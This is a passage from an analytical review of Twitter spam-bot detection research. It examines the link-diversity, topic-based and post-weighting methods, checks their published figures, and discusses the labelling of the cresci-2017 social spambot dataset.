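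The team describes the collection as having more than 600,000 tweets, but the released collection has 5.6 million, with 2,380,059 from polluters and 3,263,238 from legitimate users. The difference is unexplained. If the team used only part of the data, which part they chose could have affected the result. Spread over all 41,499 accounts, 600,000 tweets would be about 14 per account, compared with 136 in the full collection.

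It is also unclear what the team calculated. The method produces one coefficient per link, but the team reports one per class. The team may have averaged the coefficients of several links, or treated all the polluters as a single group and calculated one coefficient from their scores.

A result is inconclusive when it is about as likely if the method works as if it does not. Two coefficients of 0.5 would be unsurprising if the method were useless, but also if it worked well on single-link campaigns, for several reasons to do with the data and the calculation.

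### Why both classes could have scored 0.5

Nasim and colleagues argue from the trial that "the nature of content polluting bots" makes them hard to distinguish in traditional bot-detection datasets. This may be true, but the result has several other possible explanations.

Pooling accounts from different campaigns could have hidden the bots. Suppose the honeypot collection contained two campaigns of four accounts each, with a diversity score of 1 for every account in the first and 99 for every account in the second. Each campaign alone has a Gini coefficient of 0, the clearest possible sign of bots under this method. If we pool all eight accounts, 16 pairs differ by 98, which adds up to 1,568, or 3,136 when each pair is counted twice. The scores add up to 400, so the denominator is 2 × 8 × 400 = 6,400, and G is 0.49. The method would have identified each campaign on its own but missed both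 when they were pooled. This is only an illustration, because the team does not explain how it grouped the accounts.

The amount of data per account could explain why the legitimate users scored 0.5 instead of about 0.8. An account that appears once in the protest tweets can have shared only one link, so its score is 0. If most of the accounts that shared a news story score 0, the coefficient must be high, because it can't be lower than the proportion of zeros. For example, if eight of ten accounts score 0 and the others score 2 and 6, G is 0.85.

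The honeypot collection holds up to 200 tweets per account, so many fewer accounts would score 0. If a longer record had shown ten more links for each of the ten accounts in the example, eight would score 10, the other two would score 12 and 16, and G would fall to 0.06. Real users would not all gain the same number of links, so the fall would be smaller. Values around 0.5 are ordinary for this kind of data. The coefficient is exactly 0.5 when scores follow an exponential distribution, in which low scores are common and high ones increasingly rare. The high coefficient for legitimate links may therefore be partly due to how little of each account the team could see.

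The polluters in the honeypot collection may also have been the wrong kind for this method, which looks for accounts that post one popular link and little else. Few of them seem to fit that description. The website they linked to most often, which sold software for running Twitter bots, appeared 2,719 times, followed by a sunglasses shop with 2,348. Even the top five sites together account for fewer than 10,000 of the polluters' 2.4 million tweets. On average, polluters posted 0.65 links per tweet and 0.48 distinct links per tweet, so about three-quarters of an average polluter's links were distinct. This explanation is the closest to the team's own, but it concerns the particular spammers that the decoys caught, not content-polluting bots in general.

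Link shorteners such as Bitly could have had a similar effect, because they can give the same page many short addresses. If the team did not convert the short links back, a campaign promoting a single shop could appear to share dozens of unrelated links.

Wrong labels are another possibility. Clark, Williams and colleagues (2016), in *Sifting robotic from organic text*, tried a different detector on the honeypot collection, which uses only the text of tweets. The detector measures how many links an account posts per tweet, how similar its tweets are to one another, and how quickly it introduces new words, then flags any account far from the human average. Among the English-language accounts, it flagged 86 per cent of the polluters but also 22 per cent of the legitimate users.

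Clark and colleagues blamed this partly on harmless bots and reposters of borrowed text in the legitimate class. They labelled a random sample of 1,000 of the accounts by hand, and on that sample the detector's accuracy, measured as AUC, rose from 84 to 96 per cent. Some of the improvement may come from the labellers looking for tweets that seemed to come from a program, which is much the same thing the detector measures.

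Wrong labels probably do not fully explain the result of Nasim and colleagues. Label errors could make two different groups look the same only by mixing the classes almost completely, and then no detector could have reached 84 per cent. That figure also suggests that the polluters in this collection were not hard to distinguish, as do the classifiers trained by Lee and colleagues, which reached 98 per cent with follower data and 86 per cent with content features alone. The result shows only that one particular number, calculated in an unknown way, did not distinguish the polluters from other accounts.

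Finally, the method may not work outside the data it was designed on. The low coefficients in the protest tweets may have come from a few networks of accounts, such as the 109 created on one day, that happened to behave very uniformly. Coefficients for individual links in the honeypot collection would have helped decide between these explanations. If the accounts promoting the sunglasses shop had a coefficient near 0, the method would have worked on at least one campaign and pooling would have hidden it. A coefficient as high as that of accounts sharing ordinary news stories would have been evidence against the method.

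### A second collection without the links

The team also considered the dataset from *Classification of Twitter Accounts into Automated Agents and Human Users* (Gilani, Kochmar and Crowcroft, 2017). Four annotators had sorted accounts active in April 2016 into automated "agents" and humans, and 3,536 of these accounts were kept. The data available to Nasim and colleagues included the number of links each user had posted but not the links themselves. An account that posted one lottery link 50 times and an account that shared 50 different articles would both have a count of 50. The team could not run the method because it could not calculate a diversity score.

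We can't conclude anything about the bots in that collection from this result, because the data lacked a column the method needed. A detector that uses the number of links could still have been tested on that collection, and Gilani and colleagues used that number in their classifier.

Even with the links, the collection would have been a poor test. Gilani and colleagues wanted to detect automation whether or not it was harmful. Their annotators classed 24 of the 50 most-followed accounts as agents, in a group that included CNN and *National Geographic*. The link-diversity method is meant to treat news outlets as legitimate, so some of its correct results would have counted as errors.

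### What the volunteers' labels show

Because neither collection could settle the question, Nasim and colleagues made their own, with equal numbers of flagged and legitimate accounts. They showed three volunteers some examples of each and asked them to label the rest. Each account's final label was the one that at least two of the three chose. The method agreed with 57 per cent of these labels.

Half of the accounts in the set were flagged, so flagging accounts at random would have agreed with the volunteers about 50 per cent of the time. The method agreed 57 per cent of the time, with a *p*-value of 0.00029, which means that a result this good would be very rare if the method were guessing. The paper does not give the number of accounts, but these figures imply roughly 600. The method almost certainly did better than chance, but not by much.

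The team reports that the volunteers agreed with the method on most of the legitimate accounts and differed more over the bots. Because the sample was split equally between the two groups, the two rates of agreement must average 57 per cent, so higher agreement on the legitimate accounts means lower agreement on the bots.

| Unflagged accounts that the volunteers called legitimate | Flagged accounts that the volunteers called bots |
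|---|---|
| 60% | 54% |
| 75% | 39% |
| 90% | 24% |

In the last two rows, the volunteers thought most of the flagged accounts were not bots, so the method's precision, measured against their labels, would be below one half.

But the volunteers may have been wrong. One wrote that some accounts seemed to string words together at random, as a simple program would, and that these were hard to tell from the "messy, non-standard language" of many real users. Another suspected that many accounts were part automatic and part human, such as those that automatically announce how many followers they have gained or lost. All three found accounts in other languages very difficult to judge, even with automatic translation. The volunteers also looked at one account at a time, which can hide the coordination that the method is meant to detect. Bots may also have deleted their malicious tweets before anyone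 looked, and the team notes that no validation is reliable without those tweets.

The volunteers' labels were not fully independent of the method either. Two of the three marked an account as a bot if it had tweeted links to well-known spam sites, and the third treated such links as a sign of a bot. One of the sites they named, mojahedin.org, also appears in the team's chart of link coefficients. The volunteers may have learned to look for the same links from the examples they saw beforehand.

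Half the accounts in the study were ones the method had flagged, so the study also gives some information about precision but almost none about recall. Suppose the method missed 1,000 polluters among the roughly 50,000 accounts it did not flag. A sample of 300 of those accounts would include about six missed polluters. Even if all 849 flagged accounts were real polluters, the method would have found fewer than half of the total, but the study would show only about six errors in 600 accounts.

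The team presented these accounts as a new dataset for others to use. Testing a later detector on it would mostly measure how well the detector finds the kind of bot this method finds. A polluter that wrote chatty posts without links could be in the set only by accident, labelled "legitimate".

### Suspensions, BotOrNot and better forecasts

When the team checked the 849 flagged accounts in April 2017, Twitter had suspended 153 of them (18 per cent). The team did not report the same figure for accounts that the method had not flagged, but the random sample in the honeypot collection allows a rough comparison. It lost 21 of 19,297 accounts in three months. At that rate, about 1 per cent would disappear in the 28 months between the earliest protest tweets and the check. The sample is from years earlier, but 18 per cent is so much higher that the flagged group very probably contained an unusual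 number of accounts that broke Twitter's rules. However, some or all of the 153 could have belonged to one or two networks, in which case the suspensions would confirm those networks but give little evidence about the other accounts.

The team used BotOrNot, the Indiana University detector trained on the honeypot collection, to score the remaining 696 accounts. It gave each account a score from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.55. The team reports a standard error of 0.14, but this must be the standard deviation, the typical distance of a score from the average. With 696 accounts, a standard error of 0.14 would imply a standard deviation of 3.7, which is impossible on this scale.

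An average of 0.55 is close to the middle of the scale. Nasim and colleagues took this to mean that BotOrNot was poor at recognising the flagged accounts as bots, and concluded that existing methods are "not apt at detecting content-polluting bots" even with full information about an account. But if many of the flagged accounts were real users, an average near the middle was reasonable. Choosing between these readings requires knowing which accounts were actually bots.

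Gilani and colleagues' results give some independent support to the team's low opinion of BotOrNot. They compared it with their annotators on their own set of accounts, treating a score of 0.5 or more as "bot". BotOrNot agreed with the annotators 48 per cent of the time on average, while the annotators agreed with one another 89 per cent of the time. But the annotators labelled every kind of automation, and BotOrNot was trained mainly on spammers, so some disagreement was to be expected.

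The BotOrNot scores are more informative when broken down by the volunteers' labels. Of the flagged accounts that the volunteers agreed were bots, 65 per cent scored at least 0.5 on BotOrNot, compared with 21 per cent of those they thought the method had flagged by mistake. Nasim and colleagues give average scores of 0.556 and 0.392 for the two groups. BotOrNot therefore tended to give lower scores to the accounts that the volunteers thought were not bots, which suggests that at least some of the flags were wrong. Both could still have missed the same well-disguised bots, since both examined accounts individually.

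These averages are hard to reconcile with the average of 0.55 for the whole list. To get 0.55 from a mixture of 0.556 and 0.392, more than 90 per cent of the flagged accounts would have to be like those the volunteers confirmed. Given the overall figure of 57 per cent, the volunteers would then have disagreed with the method about most of the legitimate accounts, but the team reports the opposite. The labelled accounts were probably not typical of the full list.

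The team describes its method as comparable to BotOrNot for finding content polluters, despite using far less information. But BotOrNot scored only accounts that the link-diversity method had already flagged, so it could not find polluters that the method had missed. The team also did not report how BotOrNot scored ordinary accounts from the protest tweets. A fair comparison would run both detectors on the same accounts, with labels from an independent source.

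The team also used the method to filter the tweets that went into its forecasts in February 2017. The system stopped predicting events related to escorts, and 18 irrelevant events related to lottery tickets disappeared from that month's predictions. Users at a large Australian law enforcement agency gave positive feedback. The method was meant to remove such irrelevant predictions, and filtering out lottery adverts does this whether a person or a program posted them. The improvement therefore cannot show that the accounts were bots. The team also does not report whether the filter removed any tweets about real protests.

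### Later work on the Australian bushfires

Nasim and Mitchell, two of the five people who developed the 2018 method, later helped study a discussion in which bots were at least as hard to tell from people. *Promoting and countering misinformation during Australia's 2019-2020 bushfires* (Weber, Falzon and colleagues, 2022) covers 27,546 tweets containing the term "ArsonEmergency", posted by 12,872 accounts. Many of these tweets blamed the fires on arson, although a state inquiry found that only 11 of 11,744 fires had been lit to start a bushfire. Earlier research by Graham and Keller had indicated that bots and trolls were promoting the hashtag, and the press had widely reported this.

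Weber and colleagues tried to replicate that finding and found few bots. The most bot-like accounts presented themselves as genuine people, and after closely examining five of them, the team questioned how to tell a bot from a person who posts very repetitively. The result does not necessarily contradict the earlier research, because the team began collecting tweets only after the press reports, using searches on three days in January 2020, and Twitter may already have removed some of the inauthentic content. Nasim and colleagues had described this problem with deleted tweets two years earlier.

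The bushfire study also suggests how the link-diversity method could go wrong in a heated argument. Accounts that opposed the arson story repeatedly shared fact-based articles and official information. By the last phase of the discussion, these opponents and accounts on neither side seemed to be coordinating, and the unaffiliated accounts were sharing the opponents' links nine times as often as the supporters' links. People who join an argument to pass on the same few articles could end up with very similar diversity scores, and the method would then flag them as bots.

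## Methods for disguised spammers that gave a clear result

Two other teams had already designed methods for finding spammers who hide among ordinary posts, and both methods scored well on the honeypot collection. One compares the subjects that accounts write about, and the other searches an account's posts for the few that reveal it as a spammer. Neither method tests for automation, so both could catch a human spammer as easily as a bot.

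### Copied tweets and evenly spread topics

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting "Smart" Spammers On Social Network*, began by looking through many spammers' homepages and found two kinds of account. They called those that posted only advertising and campaign material "content polluters", a narrower use of the term than either of the earlier ones. The others, which they called fake accounts, posted ordinary-looking tweets that seemed to be copied at random from other people.

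A real person mostly writes about a few subjects, while an account that copies tweets from strangers at random covers their subjects more evenly. Each copied tweet looks genuine because a person wrote it, and only the mixture of subjects is odd. The idea depends on the copying being random, because a bot that copied a single real user would cover the same few subjects as that user.

To measure topics, Liu and colleagues used latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical model that finds groups of words that tend to occur together and treats each group as a topic. They joined all of an account's tweets into one document and set the number of topics to 15. For each account the model estimates 15 shares, which add up to 1. If *x*ᵢₖ is the share of account *i*'s text that belongs to topic *k*, the team calculated two scores from it:

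GOSS = (xᵢₖ − μₖ) / √Σᵢ (xᵢₖ − μₖ)²

LOSS = (xᵢₖ − μᵢ) / √Σₖ (xᵢₖ − μᵢ)²

The Global Outlier Standard Score (GOSS) compares an account with the others, so μₖ is the average share of topic *k* over all accounts. The Local Outlier Standard Score (LOSS) compares the topics within one account, so μᵢ is the average of that account's own shares. Together, the two scores give 30 numbers per account, and a classifier learns from labelled accounts which patterns are typical of spammers.

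LOSS is a surprising choice because it removes much of the evenness that the team had noticed. For example, a person whose shares of four topics are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 gets scores of 0.87, −0.29, −0.29 and −0.29. A copier whose shares are 0.28, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.24 gets the same scores, because the formula divides by the size of the account's own variation. LOSS can still help if a copier's small preferences are scattered over several topics. GOSS keeps the difference, since the copier is close to the average across accounts on every topic and the person is far above it on one.

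### Scores for the topic method

Liu and colleagues removed accounts with few posts from the honeypot collection, because a handful of tweets does not show a user's interests. This left 2,947 polluters and 2,218 legitimate users, about an eighth of the collection. Liu and colleagues compared their topic scores with nine of Lee and colleagues' features, which cover following, links and mentions. The table gives results for two standard classifiers, SVM and AdaBoost, under ten-fold cross-validation. The last column is calculated from precision, recall and the sizes of the two classes.

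| Features | Classifier | Precision | Recall | F1 | Legitimate users flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine earlier features | SVM | 0.895 | 0.893 | 0.894 | 14% |
| Topic scores | SVM | 0.890 | 0.988 | 0.934 | 16% |
| Nine earlier features | AdaBoost | 0.925 | 0.920 | 0.923 | 10% |
| Topic scores | AdaBoost | 0.881 | 0.976 | 0.926 | 18% |
| Both | AdaBoost | 0.952 | 0.946 | 0.949 | 6% |

The topic scores found more polluters than the earlier features did but also flagged more legitimate users. With AdaBoost, the two sets of features had almost the same F1 score, and combining them did better than either alone, so the topics added information that the earlier features lacked. The paper also reports a combined result for SVM, but its three figures are the same as those for the earlier features with AdaBoost, so one set may be a copying error.

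The baseline was weaker than it could have been because Liu and colleagues left out the random forest, which had worked best for Lee. They did use one elsewhere in the paper. They also checked the topic method's errors by hand and found that most of the wrongly flagged accounts were news sources, which cover many subjects and so resemble random copiers.

The second test used Weibo, a Chinese service similar to Twitter. The 2,197 legitimate accounts came from a competition run by the platform's owner. The team bought spam accounts from several online vendors, checked them by hand and kept 802 that it considered "smart". A random forest using the topic scores found 96 per cent of these with a precision of 0.99, so it wrongly flagged about nine legitimate users.

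### Finding the few polluting posts

An account can also hide by mixing a little spam into a lot of harmless material. *Detecting Camouflaged Content Polluters* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes its method as the first attempt at this problem, and Wu's doctoral thesis, *Misinformation Detection in Social Media* (2019), explains the method in full.

Wu first checked that disguised spammers existed. The thesis reports a sample of 1,500 polluters and 1,500 normal users, in which at least five paid workers judged whether each post broke Twitter's rules. Many of the polluters' posts broke no rule and used much the same words as normal users' posts. If a detector merges all of a polluter's posts into one text, most of the words in it will therefore be harmless.

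It would help to have a label for every post, but collections label only accounts. The method starts with crude post labels and corrects them:

1. Label every post by a known polluter 1 and every post by a normal user 0.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts a post's label from its words.
3. Give each polluter's post a weight, and lower the weight if the model's prediction for that post is far below 1.
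4. Fit the model again to the weighted labels, and repeat.

A greeting copied from a normal user gets a prediction near 0, because many similar posts carry the label 0, so its weight falls. An advertisement that resembles other polluters' advertisements keeps a high weight. Wu assumes that camouflage is random but that polluters with similar aims post similar spam.

The method minimises this sum:

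½ Σᵢ (cᵢyᵢ − vᵢ·w)² + (λ₁/2)‖w‖² + λ₂ Σᵢ |cᵢ| + (λ₃/2) Σ_g (Σ_{i in g} cᵢ)²

Here *v*ᵢ holds the word features of post *i*, *y*ᵢ is its crude label, *c*ᵢ is its weight, and *w* is the model. The first term measures the errors and the second keeps the model simple. The third pushes most weights to zero, since only a few posts should count as polluting.

The last term adds up the weights within each account *g* and squares the total, which discourages giving all the weight to a few accounts. If two accounts share a total weight of 4, the squares add up to 16 when one account has all of it and to 8 when each has 2. Wu added this term so that large campaigns would not keep the method from finding polluters in small ones.

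As written, the sum is smallest when every weight and every part of the model is zero, and the method then detects nothing. The program must either stop before reaching that point or prevent the shrinkage in a way that the thesis does not explain. Wu's algorithm limits the number of rounds, which may be enough to stop it in time.

### Scores for the post-weighting method

Wu tested the method on two sets of accounts. One has 11,470, half of them polluters caught by honeypots. In the companion paper *Adaptive Spammer Detection with Sparse Group Modeling* (2017), Wu, Hu and colleagues identify a larger version of this data as a subset of Lee, Eoff and Caverlee's honeypot collection.

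The other set has 94,535 accounts with 1,150,192 posts, which Wu sampled from Twitter under certain topics. Wu checked the accounts in May 2016 and labelled as polluters the 7.5 per cent that Twitter no longer showed as active. The table compares the method with three others. The first two use the same classifier, gradient-boosted trees, one on an account's merged posts and the other on single posts. The third, SSDM, is an earlier detector that combines text with information about who follows whom.

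| Method | Honeypot set: precision | Recall | F1 | Inactive-account set: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, merged posts | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Boosted trees, single posts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| SSDM | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Post-weighting method | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

The method had the best F1 score on both sets, but on the second it missed seven in ten polluters. Wu attributes the weaker results to the small proportion of polluters. Two other features of the data could also have lowered recall.

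The second set has only about 12 posts per account, compared with 136 in the full honeypot collection. If one in 20 of a polluter's posts is spam, a sample of 12 will contain no spam 54 per cent of the time, and a method that uses only text will then have nothing to detect. With 136 posts this would almost never happen.

The labels are also doubtful. Only 2.8 per cent of the accounts were suspended, and another 4.7 per cent were deleted, which Wu took to mean that Twitter had banned them permanently. But Nasim and colleagues, who made a similar check in 2017, explain that Twitter's API returns different codes for suspended accounts and accounts deleted by their users. Up to 63 per cent of the labelled polluters may therefore be accounts that their users deleted.

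### Why these methods separated the classes

The link-diversity method looks for single-link campaigns, which were apparently rare among the honeypot polluters, while the topic and post-weighting methods rely on the words in posts. Lee's polluters wrote a great deal about gaining followers and making money online, so their vocabulary was likely to reveal many of them.

Both methods also learned from the collection's own labels. A trained classifier can use any difference between the classes, including one that nobody predicted, whereas Nasim and colleagues had fixed their measure in advance, so it could not adjust to the collection. Training isn't essential, though, because the detector of Clark and colleagues, which compares accounts with a human average, also separated the honeypot classes fairly well. The choice of signal probably mattered more than training.

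The amount of data per account is a less likely reason. The link-diversity method was designed for sampled tweets, but the team could have used the same long records as the other teams in its honeypot trial. Longer records clearly help a method that searches for a rare polluting post, but they may have made the link-diversity result worse.

A fairer comparison would give a trained classifier only each honeypot account's own link-diversity score. If the classifier did well, the failure in 2018 would have come from averaging or pooling, and if it did no better than chance, the links themselves would have been uninformative.

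### Disguised accounts or only the class as a whole

Without type labels, nobody can calculate recall for the disguised honeypot polluters directly, but the published figures give a rough limit. With SVM, the topic method missed about 35 of the 2,947 polluters and flagged 16 per cent of the legitimate users. It would also have flagged about 16 per cent of any polluters who were indistinguishable from legitimate users by topic, and missed the rest. Since it missed only about 35 polluters in all, there could have been at most about 42 such accounts, or 1.4 per cent of the polluters.

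So either the method exposed nearly all the disguised accounts, or the accounts that Liu and colleagues kept included hardly any. Their observations favour the second explanation. They report that the honeypot spammers had narrower topics than legitimate users, because open advertisers outnumbered fake accounts. Random copying should produce the opposite pattern. Removing accounts with few posts may also have removed friend infiltrators that the decoys had caught before they began to spam.

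The topic method may even have separated the classes for reasons unrelated to spam. The legitimate users were a random sample of Twitter, whereas the polluters had approached decoys that posted in English. The team removed words with non-English characters, but this would have left most Spanish or Indonesian text in place. The model could then have formed a topic from Spanish words, and the classifier could have learned to label accounts that used them as legitimate.

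The Weibo test is better evidence, because the researchers deliberately chose disguised spammers and found that their posts were spread more evenly across topics, as predicted. But accounts from one vendor may copy from the same sources, and cross-validation puts some of them in the training data and others in the test data, so a classifier could do well by learning that vendor's habits. Training on some vendors and testing on another would have shown whether the method detects copying in general.

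For the post-weighting method, comparing results for merged and single posts gives some indication of how camouflaged the accounts were. On the honeypot set, boosted trees reached an F1 score of 0.86 either way, so merging did not hide much and most of these polluters cannot have been heavily camouflaged. On the inactive-account set, judging posts singly raised F1 from 0.10 to 0.41, which is what camouflage would produce. Wu could have tested this more directly, since paid workers had marked individual posts, but the thesis does not report whether the posts given high weights were the ones the workers had marked as breaking the rules.

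### Later results

*Adaptive Spammer Detection* casts doubt on the comparison between these methods. It tests SSDM on a set with exactly the same numbers of accounts, posts and reposts as Wu's inactive-account set, and reports a recall of 80 per cent, whereas the thesis gives 10 per cent. Wu and colleagues also report that a simple regression on each account's text had a recall of 67 per cent and a precision of 0.80, so it found more than twice as many of the labelled polluters as the post-weighting method. Neither work explains the difference. If the higher figures are right, most of the labelled polluters were easy to tell from normal users, and the post-weighting method did worse than a simple regression.

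Later researchers kept using topics to find spammers. *An Intelligent System for Multi-topic Social Spam Detection in Microblogging* (2022) takes its topics from a commercial language-analysis service and from a model built on a standard collection of newsgroup posts. It presents a new method and does not repeat the 2016 test.

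## The social spambots of Cresci et al. (2017)

The honeypot collection may contain disguised bots, but nobody can pick them out. In *The Paradigm-Shift of Social Spambots*, Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues (2017) released a collection that keeps disguised bots in separate groups, which later papers call cresci-2017. They also tested how well Twitter, crowd workers and published detectors could find these bots. They use "social spambot" to mean a spam bot that closely imitates a person.

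### Three campaigns

The collection has three groups of social spambots:

- The 991 mayoral bots worked for a candidate in Rome's 2014 mayoral election, who had hired a social media marketing firm. They had stolen photos, invented biographies and thousands of followers, and posted a few quotations, songs or videos a day. Whenever the candidate tweeted, they all retweeted it within minutes.
- The 3,457 Talnts bots spent months promoting #TALNTS, the hashtag of a phone app for hiring artists. Most of their tweets were harmless, but now and then one urged a real user to buy the app's VIP version.
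- The 464 Amazon bots mixed links to products on Amazon with ordinary tweets.

Dozens of people tried to start conversations with the mayoral bots, so the disguise worked on at least some readers.

To find these bots, the team collected the accounts that had retweeted the candidate, used the hashtag or posted suspicious Amazon links, then compared every account with all the others to look for shared behaviour. This confirmed as bots 50 per cent of the candidate's retweeters, 94.5 per cent of the hashtag's users and 89 per cent of the accounts with Amazon links. The dataset leaves out the other 990 or so retweeters, although any real supporters among them would have been the hardest people to tell from the bots.

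The same team describes the labelling in more detail in *Social Fingerprinting* (Cresci, Di Pietro and colleagues, 2017). Two postgraduate students labelled the accounts, and a PhD student settled their disagreements. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.82 for the mayoral group but only 0.35 for the Amazon group.

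The gap is smaller than it looks, because kappa depends on how common each label is. If both students called 89 per cent of the Amazon suspects bots, they would agree 81 per cent of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.35 then means they agreed on about 88 per cent of the accounts. The same calculation gives 91 per cent for the mayoral group.

The team built the genuine class by sending simple questions to random Twitter users and keeping the 3,474 who answered. A reply was good evidence at the time that a person ran the account, but this method selected people who reply to strangers. Hays and colleagues later found another oddity in this class, involving the word "earthquake". The collection also includes 2,661 older spambots, such as accounts that repeatedly posted scam links or job offers, and 3,351 fake followers that the team bought from three online sellers in 2013.

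### What Twitter suspended

The team used Twitter's API to check which accounts had survived. The group sizes differ from those above by up to three accounts, and the paper does not explain why.

| Group | Accounts | Still active | Deleted by user | Suspended | Share suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 3,474 | 3,353 | 115 | 6 | 0.2% |
| Mayoral bots | 994 | 946 | 2 | 46 | 4.6% |
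| Talnts bots | 3,457 | 3,322 | 1 | 134 | 3.9% |
| Amazon bots | 467 | 465 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Older spammers from a 2013 study | 1,000 | 889 | 25 | 86 | 8.6% |
| Older bots posting scam links | 100 | 1 | 0 | 99 | 99% |
| Fake followers | 3,351 | 851 | 38 | 2,462 | 73.5% |

Twitter had suspended 180 of the 4,918 social spambots, or 3.7 per cent. If the team had taken its labels from suspensions, as some researchers do, it would have counted the other 96 per cent as legitimate users. A suspension was still evidence that an account was a bot, since Twitter had suspended only six genuine accounts.

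Besides missing bots that look human, Twitter had not suspended most of the older spammers from the 2013 study, although their accounts dated from 2009 on average. These figures may understate Twitter's success, because the team could not collect accounts that Twitter had already suspended.

### What crowd workers saw

The team then asked crowd workers, all of them Twitter users, to classify 4,428 accounts as spambot, genuine or impossible to classify. At least three workers judged each account, and the majority answer became its label. To qualify, a worker had to answer correctly more than 70 per cent of the test questions, which covered easy cases such as older spambots and obviously genuine users. The team used the answers of 247 workers from 42 countries. It dropped 142 accounts that became unavailable during the experiment.

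| Accounts | Number | Classified correctly | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine accounts | 1,377 | 1,267 | 92.0% |
| Older spambots | 1,516 | 1,385 | 91.4% |
| Social spambots | 1,393 | 328 | 23.5% |

The workers recognised fewer than one in four social spambots. They did worst on the mayoral bots, identifying only 8 per cent. They also called 8 per cent of the genuine accounts bots, so they were no more likely to suspect a mayoral bot than a real person. They found 51 per cent of the Amazon bots. The paper gives no separate figure for the Talnts bots, but its other figures imply that the workers found about 90 of 510, or 17 per cent.

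Cresci and colleagues also measured how often the workers agreed, using Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two people. Kappa was only 0.007 for the older spambots. They concluded that the workers rarely agreed on these accounts, even though the majority was usually right. But when every account in a group is a bot and the mistakes fall at random, kappa will be close to 0 however good the workers are. If each worker recognised 82 per cent of the older spambots, a majority of three would be right 91 per cent of the time, as in the experiment, and any two workers would agree on about 70 per cent of the accounts.

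The workers had less information than the students who made the labels. They earned two cents per account and did not know about the campaigns, while the students were checking accounts that the team already suspected. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the students' success came from comparing accounts and how much from knowing what to look for. It does show how well workers label accounts under the conditions in which researchers commonly buy labels.

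If these workers had made the labels, the 2,463 accounts marked "genuine" would have included 1,065 social spambots and 131 older ones, so almost half of the class would have been bots. We can also work out how two imaginary detectors would have scored against those labels:

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every bot and flags no real user | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.72 |
| Finds every older spambot but no social spambots | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.83 |

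A perfect detector would have scored lower than one that missed every disguised bot, because 41 per cent of the perfect detector's correct flags would have counted as false alarms under the dataset's labels.

Cresci and colleagues concluded from this that annotators should compare the timelines of large groups of accounts and look for similar or synchronised behaviour, instead of judging each account separately. Earlier research had found that experts labelled bots almost perfectly, but the team pointed out that those experts were judging older kinds of spambot.

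Later collections did not always follow the guideline. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2021), in *TwiBot-20*, gave each account to five crowd workers, with a list of warning signs including repeated tweets, irrelevant links and a lack of originality. Workers qualified by getting more than 80 per cent of the clear-cut test cases right. This was a careful version of the crowd labelling that had failed on the mayoral bots, which posted varied material and had convincing profiles.

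### How published detectors did

For the third test, the team made two sets of accounts. One was half mayoral bots and half genuine accounts, and the other was half Amazon bots and half genuine accounts. The team did not test detectors on the Talnts bots, which made up 70 per cent of the social spambots.

Three of the detectors did not look for similar behaviour within a campaign:

- BotOrNot scored each account separately.
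- Chao Yang and colleagues had designed a classifier in 2013 for spammers who adapt to avoid detection. It also judged accounts one at a time.
- Miller and colleagues had published a method in 2014 that sorts accounts into clusters, using 126 features. Of these, 95 came from the text of tweets.

The other two methods looked for groups of similar accounts. Ahmed and Abulaish's method, from 2013, compares how accounts use links, hashtags, mentions and retweets. Cresci et al. had to replace its clustering step because the original put every account in one cluster. They developed the last method, digital DNA, themselves.

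| Detector | Mayoral bots found | Genuine accounts flagged | Amazon bots found | Genuine accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers | 8% | 8% | 51% | 8% |
| BotOrNot | 21% | 8% | 95% | 8% |
| Chao Yang and colleagues | 17% | 14% | 41% | 15% |
| Miller and colleagues | 36% | 30% | 31% | 35% |
| Ahmed and Abulaish, modified | 94% | 6% | 93% | 9% |
| Digital DNA | 97% | 2% | 86% | 0% |

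The paper's reported figure for BotOrNot on the Amazon set implies that BotOrNot flagged only 2 per cent of genuine accounts. The other figures in the row fit only a rate of 8 per cent, so two digits in the reported figure were probably swapped.

Only the two methods that looked for similar accounts did well on both groups. But BotOrNot, which judged each account separately, found 95 per cent of the Amazon bots, possibly because they posted product links, as did many of the honeypot polluters it was trained on. Only the mayoral bots were hard to find for every detector that did not compare behaviour across accounts.

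Even the mayoral bots stopped being hard to detect once detectors had been trained on examples of them. In *LOBO*, Echeverría, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2018) ran the newer version of BotOrNot, by then called Botometer, on the accounts they could still retrieve. It flagged 92 per cent of the mayoral bots, 99 per cent of the Talnts bots and 94 per cent of the Amazon bots. Botometer's makers had probably added the new collection to its training data. Two of them, Yang and Varol (2019), write in *Arming the public with artificial intelligence to counter social bots* that such updates are necessary because bots keep changing.

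Other classifiers trained on the collection do just as well. In *TwiBot-22*, Feng, Tan and colleagues (2022) reran 35 detectors on nine collections. The best on cresci-2017, with 98.8 per cent accuracy, was a version of the classifier that Lee, Eoff and Caverlee designed for the honeypot polluters. It judges accounts one at a time. But in a random split, the classifier has trained on accounts from the same campaigns it is tested on, a weakness shared by the Weibo test of the topic method.

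Echeverría and colleagues removed that advantage. They gathered more than 20 kinds of bot, trained a classifier on all but one kind and tested it on the kind left out. The classifier was more than 97 per cent accurate when the training data included every kind, but it sometimes found fewer than 1 per cent of the bots of a kind left out. A high score on cresci-2017 from a random split is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would do against another marketing firm's bots.

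### Behaviour as a string of letters

Digital DNA needs no labelled examples, so in principle it can find a campaign that nobody has seen before. It turns each account's history into a string with one letter per tweet: A for an ordinary tweet, C for a reply and T for a retweet. The strings can be up to 3,200 letters long, because Twitter's API supplied at most that many tweets per account. The method then looks for the longest run of letters that several accounts share.

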